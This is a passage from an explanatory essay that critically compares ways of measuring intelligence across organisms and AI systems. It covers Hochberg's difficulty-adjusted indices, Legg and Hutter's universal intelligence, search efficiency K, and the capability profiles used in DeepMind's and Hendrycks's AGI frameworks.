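Gaining half of the available information may be a good result for one system and a poor one for another, so both versions define difficulty as D = C/Q. C is the complexity of the goal, meaning the information on the best path. Q is the ability expected of the agent on goals of this kind, and it falls as the goal becomes less familiar. Hochberg calls Q challenging to estimate and suggests using an interrogator's judgement or a benchmark averaged over a population.

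He then uses difficulty to adjust the index, giving Î in the table, and bases his formulas for the effects of outside help and evolution on Î. The other symbols in the last two rows belong to these formulas, which come up below.

| Quantity | 2024 version | 2025 version |
|---|---|---|
| Index adjusted for difficulty (Î) | (C/Q) × (I/Q) | C × I / Q |
| Adjusted index with outside help | C/(iP + Q) × I{P}/Q | C × I{P} / (iP + Q) |
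| Evolutionary change in a trait, in proportion to | p × Î of the variant / population mean | p × (Î of the variant − mean Î) / mean Î |

The 2024 adjustment divides by Q twice, which makes the units inconsistent. Hochberg describes D, I and Q as all made up of terms in units of information. But if C and Q are in bits, D and I are pure numbers, and dividing by Q again gives a result "per bit". Suppose C is 16 bits, Q is 4 bits and I is 0.375, which gives an adjusted index of 0.375. In bytes, C is 2 and Q is 0.5, and the same performance scores 3. Changing the unit multiplies every score by the same factor, so rankings stay the same, but a single score means little.

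Dividing twice also favours agents that people expect little of. A second agent attempting the same goal with Q = 8 and I = 0.875 would score about 0.22 under the 2024 formula, below the first agent's 0.375, but 1.75 under the 2025 formula, above the first agent's 1.5.

With Q in bits, the units of the 2025 adjustment are consistent. I is the information gained divided by C, so multiplying by C gives back the information gained, and the adjusted index is the number of bits gained divided by the number expected. A score of 1 means that the system did as well as expected. The goal's complexity cancels out, so gaining 8 bits of a 16-bit goal scores the same as gaining all of an 8-bit goal, if the expectation is the same. Hochberg still loosely describes high intelligence as a case where C is much larger than Q and Q is about equal to I, although Q is an amount of information and I is a fraction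 that can't exceed 1.

For a common scale, it matters a lot whether Q is the performance expected of each particular system or one benchmark for all of them. If Q is specific to each system, a slime mould that gains 2 bits when observers expected 1 scores 2, while a child who gains 10 bits as expected scores 1. The score then measures how far a system exceeds its usual standard, and few people would take it to show that the slime mould is more intelligent. If Q is the same for all systems, dividing by it doesn't change their ranking on any single goal. Dividing by Q is most useful for combining results from several goals, each with its own benchmark.

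### Outside help and evolution

A proxy, such as a tool, a teacher or an AI system, raises the adjusted index by improving performance and lowers it by making the goal easier. In the formulas, I{P} is the system's performance with proxy P, and iP, the amount by which the proxy reduces difficulty, is added to the expected ability Q.

Suppose a system with an expected ability of 4 bits gains 4 bits of a 16-bit goal unaided. Its adjusted index in the 2025 version is 1. A proxy for which iP is 8 bits raises the expectation to 12 bits. If the system gains 12 bits with this help, its index stays at 1. If it gains only 8, its index falls to 0.67, even though its performance has doubled. By this formula, a person who starts using a language model could complete more of a task and still get a lower score. That seems reasonable if the index is used to judge the person alone, but odd if it is used to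 judge the person and the model together.

An experiment can supply only some of these quantities. O'Brien, Mitchell and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive segmentation and fluid reasoning in childhood*, gave 115 children aged six to ten puzzles in which they had to draw the missing item of a two-by-two pattern. The children did one version with the puzzle whole and another with it already broken into parts, which in effect did some of the planning for them. Comparing the two versions measures performance with and without the proxy, but it doesn't measure iP separately. A researcher could infer iP from the improvement in the children's scores, but then the two effects would cancel by construction and the index would never change.

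The evolutionary formula compares the score of one variant of a trait that contributes to intelligence with the population mean, and p is the task's contribution to fitness. The 2024 formula uses a plain ratio, which is positive even for a variant that scores below average, so as written it implies that selection favours that variant too. The 2025 formula uses the relative difference instead. With p = 0.2, a variant scoring 10% above the mean gets +0.02, and one scoring 10% below gets −0.02.

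### What the formulas are for

Hochberg concedes in the 2025 version that the indices "will not be practical to estimate, particularly for biological systems". Calculating them requires a list of the subgoals, the useful information at each, and the best path among all those the system could have taken. This information is available for a small board game, because the rules fix every possible position, but nobody has it for what a crow does in a morning. The indices also leave out how a system learns, why it chose one subgoal over another, and when it stops, and they credit an animal for the subgoals it visited even if it died in the attempt.

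He intends them as a first step towards making the theory's concepts exact, and thinks they reveal relationships that could contribute to a predictive theory. He also suggests tracking performance relative to expected ability over many similar tasks, to measure the benefits of training or experience or to compare successive AI models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. Making the concepts exact is the more convincing aim, because writing "good planning" as a ratio exposed a fault that was hard to see in the verbal definition, and the next version corrected it. Tracking improvement is also worthwhile, but in practice it would rely on ordinary test scores, which researchers can compare without the rest of the formalism.

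The 2025 version adds one measure that is much closer to something people can observe. Hochberg first expresses the information in a result as −log₂(p), where p is the probability that the system arrives at it by a given route. A result with a probability of 1 in 16 therefore carries 4 bits. On its own this would give a fluke more credit than a reliable success, but he argues that information has value only relative to a reference. His indicator at a subgoal is accordingly

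I(n) = log₂P₁(n) − log₂P₀(n)

where P₁ belongs to the system and P₀ to a baseline, such as random noise, a benchmark or the system's own past ability. If one reads both as probabilities of success, a crow that finds hidden food on half its attempts, where random digging succeeds 1 time in 16, scores 3 bits. A system that does worse than the baseline gets a negative score.

This version needs only success rates, which testers can estimate for a crow or a computer program without knowing its subgoals. The score still depends heavily on the baseline. Even a mediocre chess program would score far more bits than the crow, mainly because random moves almost never beat a competent chess player. With random search as the baseline, the indicator is also close to search efficiency, a rival measure also meant to put every system on one numerical scale.

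## Measuring every system with a single number

Chance is an attractive baseline for a common scale because it does not favour any species or machine. IQ is defined relative to the human average, but researchers can compare a crow, a slime mould or a computer program with random behaviour.

A single number also produces fewer ties than ability levels do and allows any two systems to be compared, but if it covers many tasks, they have to be weighted. *Universal Intelligence* points out that even a broad IQ test reflects its makers' culture and theories in the problems it includes and the weight it gives them. Legg and Hutter try to avoid this by taking the weights from the mathematics of computation.

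### Universal intelligence

To turn "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" into a formula, a tester needs a way to tell any system its goal. Instructions in words would exclude cats and dogs. Legg and Hutter therefore use reward, a number that shows how well the agent is doing, much as an animal trainer uses treats. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and wins a dollar for each correct guess. Always guessing "one" is best if the coins are fair. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices and changes its guess.

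The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−L(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here μ is an environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in it. L(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. (Legg and Hutter write K for this, but K has another meaning in the rival measure below.) Σ adds up the results for every environment a computer program can describe.

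Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in any environment to 1, so they don't have to choose how much early rewards should count. Without this limit, the ranking of two agents can depend on how many turns are counted. Suppose one agent earns 0.9 per turn from the start, while another explores for 80 turns, averaging 0.2, and then earns 1 per turn. After 100 turns the first agent leads by 90 to 36, but after 1,000 turns the second leads by 936 to 900. With the limit, the rewards in each environment determine how much speed matters there.

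The term 2^(−L(μ)) halves an environment's weight for each extra bit of complexity. An environment that takes 20 bits to describe has about a thousandth of the weight of one that takes 10, so a perfect score in the 20-bit environment adds about as much to the total as a score of 0.001 in the 10-bit one.

The weights have to shrink because equal weights on infinitely many environments would not give a finite sum, but this doesn't explain why simple environments should weigh more. Legg and Hutter justify that choice with Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, an IQ test may ask for the number after 2, 4, 6, 8. A fourth-degree polynomial fits these numbers and continues with 58, but the testers expect 10 because it follows from a simpler pattern. Giving more weight to simple environments rewards agents, on average, for choosing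 the simpler pattern.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to success in decisions but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. Weighting all problems equally, however, would give a child and a slime mould the same score. This follows from the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that if every possible problem is equally likely, no method does better on average than any other. In *AI Evaluation*, Hernández-Orallo (2016) replies that real problems come from physical laws and living things, so problems without any pattern are less likely than the theorems assume. This is a good reason to give regular environments more weight, but it does not show that the weight should halve with each added bit of complexity.

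The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, also scores very low because it could only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A basic learning program that remembers which action has brought the most reward after each observation scores higher than both, and one that remembers the last two turns scores higher still.

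The next improvement is looking ahead. In an environment modelled on a playground slide, resting at the bottom earns a small reward, climbing earns nothing, and sliding down earns 16 times as much as resting. A program that considers only the next reward mostly stays at the bottom, while one that considers the next two rewards will climb. In Hochberg's terms, this is a move from solving towards planning, and the formula gives it a higher score without listing planning as a separate ability.

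AIXI, a theoretical agent that always chooses the action with the highest expected reward, given everything it has observed and the weights of all the environments, ranks highest. Legg and Hutter are unsure where people would rank, but suggest they might not score so high compared with some learning programs, because much of the human brain is specialised for processing information from human senses.

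No agent can score exactly 0, because some environments give rewards whatever the agent does. A symmetric version of the measure pairs every environment with an equally weighted twin in which the rewards are reversed, so a random agent scores exactly one half. A stone, treated as an agent that always does the same thing, also scores one half, because whatever it gains in one environment it loses in the twin. Any agent that ignores its rewards therefore scores one half, which seems a fair place to put "no intelligence" on the scale.

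Nobody can calculate the score exactly. Finding the shortest program for an environment requires ruling out all the shorter ones, and no general method can tell whether a given program will eventually produce an answer or run for ever. Legg and Hutter accept this because they are proposing a definition rather than a test. They compare it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no regularity, although any actual test checks for only some regularities.

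Legg and Veness (2011) call the universal intelligence measure "only asymptotically computable", which means that a calculation can approach the true value but never reach it. A tester could still estimate the score by generating short programs at random, using them as environments and weighting the results by program length. Legg and Veness worked on building such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

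### The choice of reference machine

A program's length depends on the programming language, and the formula's "reference machine" plays the role of that language. Changing the machine alters the length of the shortest program by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator from one language to the other. But each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so even a 20-bit translator can change that weight by a factor of about a million. Legg and Hutter conceded that the ranking of agents can change with the machine, though they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents and simple machines.

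*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how large the effect can be. Hutter therefore co-wrote the main objection to his own measure. For example, an environment might give an agent the maximum reward forever if its first move is "left" and nothing forever if its first move is "right". One can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. Every agent that starts with "left" then scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with "right" scores below 0.001, however clever it is afterwards.

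A subtler construction uses an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows a chosen rule, and gives no further reward once the agent breaks it. If this environment has enough weight, following the rule is nearly the best any agent can do. The rule can be anything a computer could carry out, including "do nothing". AIXI, the most intelligent agent on its own reference machine, can score close to the minimum on another machine.

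Leike and Hutter consider these machines unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory account of what makes a machine natural. One suggestion is to allow only machines that can imitate a standard machine, and be imitated by it, using a short translator. This excludes little, because a machine rigged to give ordinary environments about a thousandth of their usual weight needs only about 10 extra bits to imitate the standard one. Somebody also still has to choose the standard. Markus Müller tried to derive a unique choice from how easily each machine can simulate the others, but no stable solution exists.

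Legg and Hutter's formula still requires a choice of weights, which is made by choosing a reference machine. This is like deciding whether to count the crow's memory double, but for infinitely many tasks at once, which makes the effects much harder to see. Reasonable choices of machine may still give the same ranking of a child and a slime mould, and the ranking of Legg and Hutter's simple agents was not particularly sensitive to natural choices of machine.

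### The 2011 prototype tests

A team in Valencia built a simplified test on these principles. In *Análisis de primeros prototipos de tests de inteligencia universales*, Insa Cabrera (2011) gave it to 20 people and a simple learning program. The program used Q-learning, a standard method that keeps a table of the expected reward for each action in each situation and updates the table after every move.

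The test had seven exercises, each in a small world of connected cells, with three cells in the first and nine in the last. Two characters called Good and Evil moved through the cells, both following the same repeating pattern. The test-taker gained reward by sharing a cell with Good and lost it by sharing one with Evil, so doing well meant predicting where Good would go next. Rewards ranged from −1 to 1, and random moves would average 0. The whole test allowed 350 moves, which takes a person a little over 20 minutes.

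The people were doctoral students, researchers and lecturers aged 20 to 50. They saw coloured cells and neutral symbols on a screen, and their instructions did not mention Good and Evil. The program received the same layout as a string of ones and zeros. It did the same seven exercises as each person, in the same worlds with the same patterns.

The program earned an average reward of 0.259 and the people 0.237, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.51). Both did worse in more complex exercises, but the correlation between complexity and reward was stronger for the program (−0.44) than for the people (−0.26).

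Insa Cabrera concluded that people and machines can both take a test that isn't designed around humans, but that this test does not place them properly on one scale. Q-learning matched university researchers on it despite not being very intelligent, so the test must be missing something. The thesis attributes this mainly to the weights given to different environments. If simple environments are by far the most common, a test will almost never include one that rewards using knowledge from earlier tasks or dealing with other intelligent agents, both of which people are good at. The thesis proposes environments that adapt to the test-taker's level and contain other learning systems.

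Some details of the test also favoured the program. Insa Cabrera had tuned its two settings by trying 400 combinations in 1,000 sessions each. Most of the people said they had not understood how the exercises worked until about halfway through, and many found the colours distracting, so their scores may understate their ability. With 20 people, the test could also have missed a modest difference.

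The thesis assumes, without testing it, that people are far more intelligent than Q-learning, and treats a result that does not show this as a fault in the test. That is a reasonable way to check whether a score should be called intelligence, but it brings back the human standard that the designers had worked to remove, which is a problem for anyone who wants a neutral scale. The alternative is to accept the result and conclude that people are mediocre at this kind of task, as Legg and Hutter had suspected they might be.

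### Search efficiency

Chis-Ciure and Levin (2025), in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, also start from chance, but they measure one problem at a time and so avoid weighting infinitely many environments. Michael Levin is a biologist known for work on how groups of cells build and repair bodies, and the measure is meant to apply to cells and tissues as well as to whole animals. It is

K = log₁₀(cost of blind search / cost of the system's own search)

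Blind search means making random permitted moves until one reaches the goal. A system that does as well as blind search has K = 0, and one that does worse has a negative K. If a system reaches the goal with a hundredth of the resources blind search needs, K is 2, and each further point means another tenfold reduction.

Both costs depend on the problem, which Chis-Ciure and Levin describe in five parts. They adapted this description from Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's work on human problem-solving, in which a problem was defined only by its states and moves.

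| Part of the problem | Meaning | Amoeba following a chemical | Flatworm regrowing its head |
|---|---|---|---|
| States | The situations the system can be in, including the start and the goal | Positions on the cell's surface, in about 500 patches | Numbers of cells of each kind, and voltages along the body |
| Operators | The basic moves, each with a cost | Pushing out part of the cell, about every 15 seconds | Cells dividing, migrating and specialising |
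| Constraints | Moves that are physically impossible | Bulges that would tear the membrane | Signals that fix which end becomes the head |
| Evaluation | How good a state is for the system | Energy used per unit of distance | How far the body is from its normal shape |
| Horizon | How many steps ahead count | About 1 step of 0.3 seconds | About 22,000 steps of 1 second |

Chis-Ciure and Levin acknowledge that the horizons are educated guesses. The flatworm's horizon is based on a phase of about six hours in the life of its stem cells. The length of this phase may limit how quickly the tissue can respond, but it is not evidence that the tissue looks ahead.

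In the first worked example, a *Dictyostelium discoideum* amoeba follows a chemical signal to food 100 micrometres away, about ten times its own length. Chis-Ciure and Levin estimate that a blind search would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds, which is the distance squared divided by the rate at which such cells spread out when wandering at random (30 to 40 square micrometres per minute). They assume the guided trip takes about 100 seconds, so the amoeba is 150 to 200 times as efficient as a blind search, and K is between 2.18 and 2.30.

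They note that another common formula for random walks would halve the blind time and lower K by 0.3. The figure for the guided trip matters more. It implies a speed of 60 micrometres per minute, which seems fast for a crawling amoeba. At 10 micrometres per minute, K would be about 1.4 to 1.5, and the amoeba would still do much better than chance.

The second example gives a much higher K. Barium chloride in the water destroys the head of the flatworm *Dugesia japonica*, usually within three days. By day 37, the worm has grown a new head that tolerates barium. About 2,700 gene transcripts differ in activity between the new head and a normal one. Chis-Ciure and Levin assume that tolerance requires changes to a particular ten of these, which leaves about 5.6 × 10²⁷ possible combinations. They also assume that 100,000 stem cells each try one new combination every 30 hours. Trying them all would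 take about 6 × 10²⁷ seconds, while the worm needs 3.2 million seconds. K is therefore about 21, meaning the worm is roughly 10²¹ times faster than a search through every combination.

They call this a conservative estimate because it leaves out many genes that might be involved, but other assumptions favor a high K. If changing five genes were enough, the same calculation would give a K of about 8.6. If a million different combinations worked equally well, blind search would find one about a million times sooner and K would fall by 6. Nobody knows how many genes must change or how many combinations would work. The worm may also have inherited a general response to chemical stress that happens to work against barium, in which case it did not search among billions of billions of combinations.

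Neither calculation uses the problem as the table describes it. The table lists the amoeba's states as patches on its surface, but its K comes from the distance it travels. The flatworm's states are listed as cell numbers and voltages, but its K comes from combinations of genes. Both calculations also use time, although they are supposed to use physical work, such as energy. These mismatches matter because Chis-Ciure and Levin insist that K has a value only relative to a well-defined problem.

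### What K can compare

K may be a poor measure of intelligence in general, as binary search shows. This very simple program finds an item in a sorted list by looking at the middle entry, discarding the half that cannot contain the item, and repeating. In a list of a million items it needs about 20 steps, while blind guessing needs about a million. Its K is therefore log₁₀(1,000,000/20), or about 4.7, well above the amoeba's 2.2. Yet binary search is a few lines of code that cannot learn, and hardly anyone would call it more intelligent than an amoeba, which finds food, avoids danger and repairs itself.

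The score also rises if the list gets longer. For a trillion items, binary search needs about 40 steps and K is 10.4, although the program is the same. Chis-Ciure and Levin say that K corrects for the difficulty of a task because both costs grow with the size of the problem, but the two costs need not grow at the same rate. Doubling the amoeba's distance from the food, for example, doubles the time for the guided trip but quadruples the time for the random walk, so K rises by 0.3 although the amoeba is no cleverer.

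These difficulties disappear when both systems work on the same problem. If one program finds an item in 20 steps and another in 200, the first program's K is higher by 1, however many steps blind search takes, because that number is the same for both and cancels out. Such comparisons are sound, but they don't need a blind-search baseline, since one could compare 20 with 200 directly. The baseline is needed only to compare systems on different problems, and then the result depends on how each problem is defined.

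The strongest defence of K against the binary-search example is Chis-Ciure and Levin's definition of intelligence, in the spirit of William James, as effective search *despite unforeseen obstacles*. Binary search fails if someone shuffles the list, while an amoeba can often get round an obstacle. If a tester measured K over many variations of a problem, including some new to the system, the program's advantage would probably vanish. The flatworm example comes closer to such a test than the amoeba one, because barium is an unusual challenge for a worm. But the formula does not require these variations, so two researchers could each report a K for the same animal when only one had tested its flexibility.

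Chis-Ciure and Levin anticipate much of this criticism. Their example is a small piece of brain tissue with 10,000 neurons, where blind search might range over connection strengths, firing rates or whole sequences of signals, and each choice would give a different K. They reply that using the measure requires researchers to state such choices openly and shows how much they matter. They give the same answer to the philosopher Carrie Figdor, who objects to comparing cognitive functions across lineages. In their view, even simple organisms do far better than chance under conservative assumptions.

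The K values are good evidence that an amoeba's behaviour is goal-directed in some measurable way. They give weaker support for placing amoebas, flatworms and the vertebrate brain on one scale. Stating the assumptions lets other researchers check each number, but it does not make a K of 2 for reaching food and a K of 21 for regrowing a head amounts of the same thing.

### Adaptability and the comparison with current AI

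*Are Biological Systems More Intelligent Than Artificial Intelligence?* (Bennett, 2024) also uses efficiency to argue that organisms are more intelligent than today's AI. It equates intelligence with adaptability, mainly the ability to learn from few examples and with little energy. In this sense, one system is more intelligent than another if it learns the same task from fewer examples.

Bennett attributes the organisms' advantage to their ability to adapt at every level. Cells, organs and whole animals all adjust to their circumstances, and each cell can pursue goals of its own. In a computer, an AI model runs on a software library, which runs on a chip. Learning usually changes only the top layer, the model, while the lower layers stay as engineers built them. Bennett compares this to an inflexible bureaucracy.

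Three mathematical proofs support the argument. The first two show that when many rules of behaviour fit what a system has experienced so far, the best one for coping with new tasks is the "weakest", meaning the one that rules out the fewest future behaviours. The third shows that how weak a rule the upper layers can adopt depends on the layers below, so fixed lower layers limit adaptability higher up. Bennett also disagrees with Legg and Hutter about simplicity, which he thinks is an unreliable guide when a system interacts with its surroundings. He cites experiments in which a system that selected weak rules outperformed one that selected simple rules by 110 to 500%.

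The proofs establish a limit on what a system with fixed layers can achieve, other things being equal. They don't show how close any existing organism or AI system comes to its limit, and Bennett calls the results "purely theoretical". His main example of the difference in practice is a lab-grown collection of cells that learned to play the video game Pong from fewer samples than conventional learning programs. He adds that the result depended heavily on conditions the experimenters set up. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* also says that current AI largely lacks the flexibility and continual self-improvement of organisms, but this is a general assessment, not a measurement on Bennett's scale.

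Legg and Hutter would not count energy use. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, they argue, nobody would call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain is smaller. Their measure does reward fast learning, so both approaches favor systems that learn from fewer examples.

Even the number of examples depends on when the count starts. A trained language model can often learn a new task from a few examples in its instructions, which makes it look efficient, but the count becomes enormous if it includes its training text. A child learns to talk from far less language, but starts with a brain that evolution shaped over hundreds of millions of years. Some critics therefore attribute the apparent advantage of organisms to built-in knowledge of their surroundings. Bennett replies that this only replaces the question of what intelligence is with the question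 of what that built-in knowledge is. A tester who has to score the child and the model still has to decide whether to count what each started with.

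## Describing each system by a profile of abilities

Anyone who sums up intelligence in one number has to choose weights, a baseline or a starting point for the count, and other reasonable choices can reverse the ranking. A profile, with separate scores and no total, avoids or at least postpones that choice. It also lets a reader see that one system remembers well but reasons badly while another does the opposite.

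### Comparing profiles without a total

Suppose, with invented numbers, that testers have scored three systems on three abilities.

| System | Memory | Reasoning | Perception | Plain total | Total with memory doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | 5 | 16 | 24 |
| B | 6 | 3 | 4 | 13 | 19 |
| C | 4 | 9 | 5 | 18 | 22 |

A does at least as well as B on every ability and better on two, so it ranks above B under the cautious rule. The rule doesn't rank A against C, because A scores higher on memory and C scores higher on reasoning. It doesn't rank B against C either. With equal weights, C comes first, by 18 to 16, but doubling the weight of memory puts A first, by 24 to 22. A and C tie when memory has one and a half times the weight of reasoning, because A's 4-point lead on memory then counts as 6 points, the same as C's lead on reasoning. The weight of perception doesn't affect the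 order of A and C, since they have the same score on it.

No weights put B ahead of A, as long as every ability has a positive weight. The cautious rule therefore keeps exactly the rankings that people with different priorities would all accept. It also uses only the order of the scores within each column, whereas adding memory to reasoning assumes that a point of one is worth a point of the other. Changing the memory scores from 8, 6 and 4 to 80, 7 and 1 would not affect any of the rule's results.

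The number of pairs that stay unranked depends partly on how many abilities are compared. If scores on different abilities were unrelated and never tied, the chance that one of two randomly chosen systems leads on all k abilities would be 2^(1−k), which is 1 in 4 for three abilities and 1 in 512 for ten. Ranked pairs are more common when scores tend to rise together. An unranked pair may be unhelpful to someone who has to pick one system for a job, but that person usually knows what the job requires and can weight the abilities accordingly.

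A system's profile depends heavily on how testers turn results on single test items into a score for a whole ability, and the main proposals do this differently.

### Google DeepMind's ten faculties

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's framework for judging how close AI systems are to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means matching the full range of human cognitive abilities. Shane Legg, who proposed the universal intelligence measure with Hutter, is a co-author, but this framework does not combine its results into a total score.

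It lists ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions (such as planning and holding back a habitual response). The other two, problem solving and social cognition, are composite because they draw on several basic faculties.

The list by Burnell and colleagues covers what a system can accomplish, not how. For example, it does not divide memory into short-term and long-term stores, because that division reflects the human brain and may not apply to a machine. In the list, planning is one of six executive functions, and problem solving depends on it. Hochberg says instead that planning depends on solving, but by "solving" he means a single step, while Burnell and colleagues mean the whole process of overcoming an obstacle.

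The protocol has three stages:

1. Testers give the AI system many tasks, each aimed at a particular faculty. They keep the tasks private so that no system can have trained on the answers, vary the format and difficulty, and have an independent party check the results.
2. A large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and tools. Burnell and colleagues suggest a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, the equivalent of finishing high school in the United States.
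3. For each faculty, the testers calculate what percentage of these people the system outperforms. The ten percentages form its profile.

Testers could score a faculty by combining the results of its tasks or by fitting an item-response model, a statistical model that estimates each test-taker's ability and each item's difficulty from the pattern of right and wrong answers. Burnell and colleagues leave the choice open. Simple averaging still requires weights within each faculty, since someone has to decide, for example, how much planning should count within executive functions.

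The percentage of people a system outperforms is a suitable measure of how close AI is to humans, but it gives little information outside the human range. A calculator slightly faster than the best human at arithmetic and one a million times faster both outperform 100% of the sample. Below the human range, a slime mould and a crow would both score close to zero on most of the listed abilities.

Even within the human range, the percentages are easy to misread. Burnell and colleagues describe a system above the median on all ten faculties as matching the cognitive capabilities of at least half the sample, but the system may beat a different half on each faculty. If the ten scores were unrelated, a system at the median on every faculty would outscore only about 1 person in 1,024 on all of them. The real share would be higher because people's scores on different faculties are related.

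The three profiles in the paper describe hypothetical systems. Many of the tests needed to profile real systems did not exist, so Google launched a contest to create them. *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced the contest in March. It offered $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps in testing: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition.

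A set of turn-based games won the prize for executive functions. In *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, co-designer zxsimon reports that all five human testers found the games trivial, while some AI models failed. In one game, the player can gather resources each turn or spend several turns building a farm that produces them, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's models, spent five days on a farm that could no longer be ready in time, wrote that this had been a critical mistake, and kept building. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B found its best match-up on the third turn but kept retesting worse ones until about turn 13, when the rules changed.

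zxsimon attributes the second failure to a mixture of poor working memory and poor flexibility. The framework counts both as executive functions, so the game can lower a system's score on that faculty without showing which of the two is weak. zxsimon also doubts that any single way of wording the instructions reveals what a model can do, and knows of little evidence linking such games to performance at real work. Five testers are also far from the representative sample that the protocol requires. The games are therefore better evidence that some models have odd gaps than of where those models rank among people.

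### A definition of AGI from human ability testing

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar for AGI at a well-educated adult, whom the AI must at least equal in both the range of its cognitive abilities and its skill at each. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results. The model has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as visual processing below it, and many narrow abilities, such as mentally rotating a shape, at the bottom.

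The definition has ten domains worth 10 points each. These are the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-4 from 2023 and GPT-5 from 2025:

| Domain | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
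| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Hendrycks and colleagues divide each domain's 10 points among narrower abilities. A grader tries the system on tasks of each kind, awards points and adds them up. There is no fixed set of questions, so graders can use the best tests available at the time, but two graders may disagree. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction is worth 4 points, deduction and understanding other minds 2 each, and planning and adapting to unstated rules 1 each. Planning is one of the two abilities on which Hochberg builds his theory, but here it has the same weight as skill with a mouse pointer, such as drawing circles quickly, which falls under speed.

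GPT-5 scores at least as high as GPT-4 in every domain and higher in seven, so it ranks higher under the cautious rule without any weights. The weights affect only the size of the gap. If memory storage made up half the total and the other nine domains shared the rest equally, GPT-5 would score about 32% instead of 57%, and GPT-4 about 15% instead of 27%.

The total has attracted more criticism than the profile. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, points out that a system with 90% on speed and nothing on memory storage would still earn 9 points from speed alone, and asks whether a system that cannot retain anything new is generally intelligent. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) notes that the total is an arithmetic mean, so a strength in one domain makes up for a weakness in another, point for point. That fits badly with Hendrycks and colleagues' comparison of a mind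 to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power. A geometric mean multiplies the scores instead of adding them, so both models would score zero overall because of their zeros on memory storage, and the large difference between them would disappear.

Hendrycks and colleagues concede most of this. They call equal weights one of many possible choices and warn that a system with a total of 90% could still have a kind of amnesia, so they recommend reporting the profile along with the total. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits them with taking the domains from a theory that they cannot revise to suit a verdict about AI. But it notes that they still choose the weights, the rule for combining scores and how to adapt human tests to machines, and it calls for disclosure of those choices.

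### Rating tasks by what they require

A third way to build a profile starts with what the tasks require. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) explain it with a high jumper in *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks*. An athlete's 85% success rate is little help in predicting her next jump if we don't know how high the bars were, whereas knowing that she can clear two metres lets us make a prediction for any bar. Similarly, a tester who knows how much memory or reasoning each question requires can work out the level at which a system starts to fail.

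Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues developed such scales for AI in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), with 18 rubrics for rating what a question demands. *Scales++* (2025), which uses the scales to choose smaller sets of test questions, lists dimensions such as logical reasoning, spatial reasoning, modelling other minds and five kinds of knowledge. The language model GPT-4o uses the rubrics to rate each question from 0 to 5 on each dimension. A puzzle about seating guests, for example, might get 3 for logical reasoning and 0 for knowledge of natural science. For each dimension, a curve then shows how often a system succeeds at each level of demand, and the system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time. A system that answers 90% of questions correctly at level 2, 50% at level 3 and 10% at level 4 has an ability of 3.

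Most questions require several abilities at once, so a wrong answer does not reveal which one was lacking. Prunty and colleagues handle this with a statistical model. For each ability a question requires, they calculate a margin:

margin = log(capability of the system) − demand of the question

The model combines the margins, meaning the gaps between a system's abilities and the task's demands, into a probability of success. Suppose a system is 2 units above the demand on one ability and 1 unit below it on another. If strengths fully make up for weaknesses, the average margin of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of success (leaving out a constant that is the same for all systems). If only the weakest ability matters, the chance is 27%. Prunty and colleagues use a rule between these two, which gives 41%. The model then uses thousands of right and wrong answers to estimate the abilities most likely to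 have produced them, with a range of uncertainty for each.

In a test on 20 simulated systems with preset capabilities, the method recovered the shape of each profile well, with a correlation of 0.92 between true and estimated strengths and weaknesses. It recovered overall height only when all the systems were assumed to share the same constant. The correlation for height was 0.98 with this assumption and 0.12 when each system had its own constant, because raising all of a system's capabilities by one unit and lowering its constant by one unit leaves every prediction unchanged. A shared constant is a reasonable assumption for a group of language models, but a much bolder one for a language model and a crow. The simulation also used the same rule to generate the answers and to analyse them, so it does not show that real systems follow that rule.

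Prunty and colleagues then profiled six models from Google and OpenAI on nearly 20,000 questions from existing tests. All six profiles had similar shapes, with the models strongest on factual knowledge, language, and social cognition, and weakest on planning, reasoning about the use of objects, and object permanence (the knowledge that things still exist when out of sight). Comparisons between abilities are less reliable than comparisons between models. Prunty and colleagues say that level 4 on one rubric is not equivalent in absolute terms to level 4 on another, so a higher score for factual knowledge than for planning does not necessarily mean that a model is more capable in that area. The questions were also mostly text, and very few reached level 4 on any ability.

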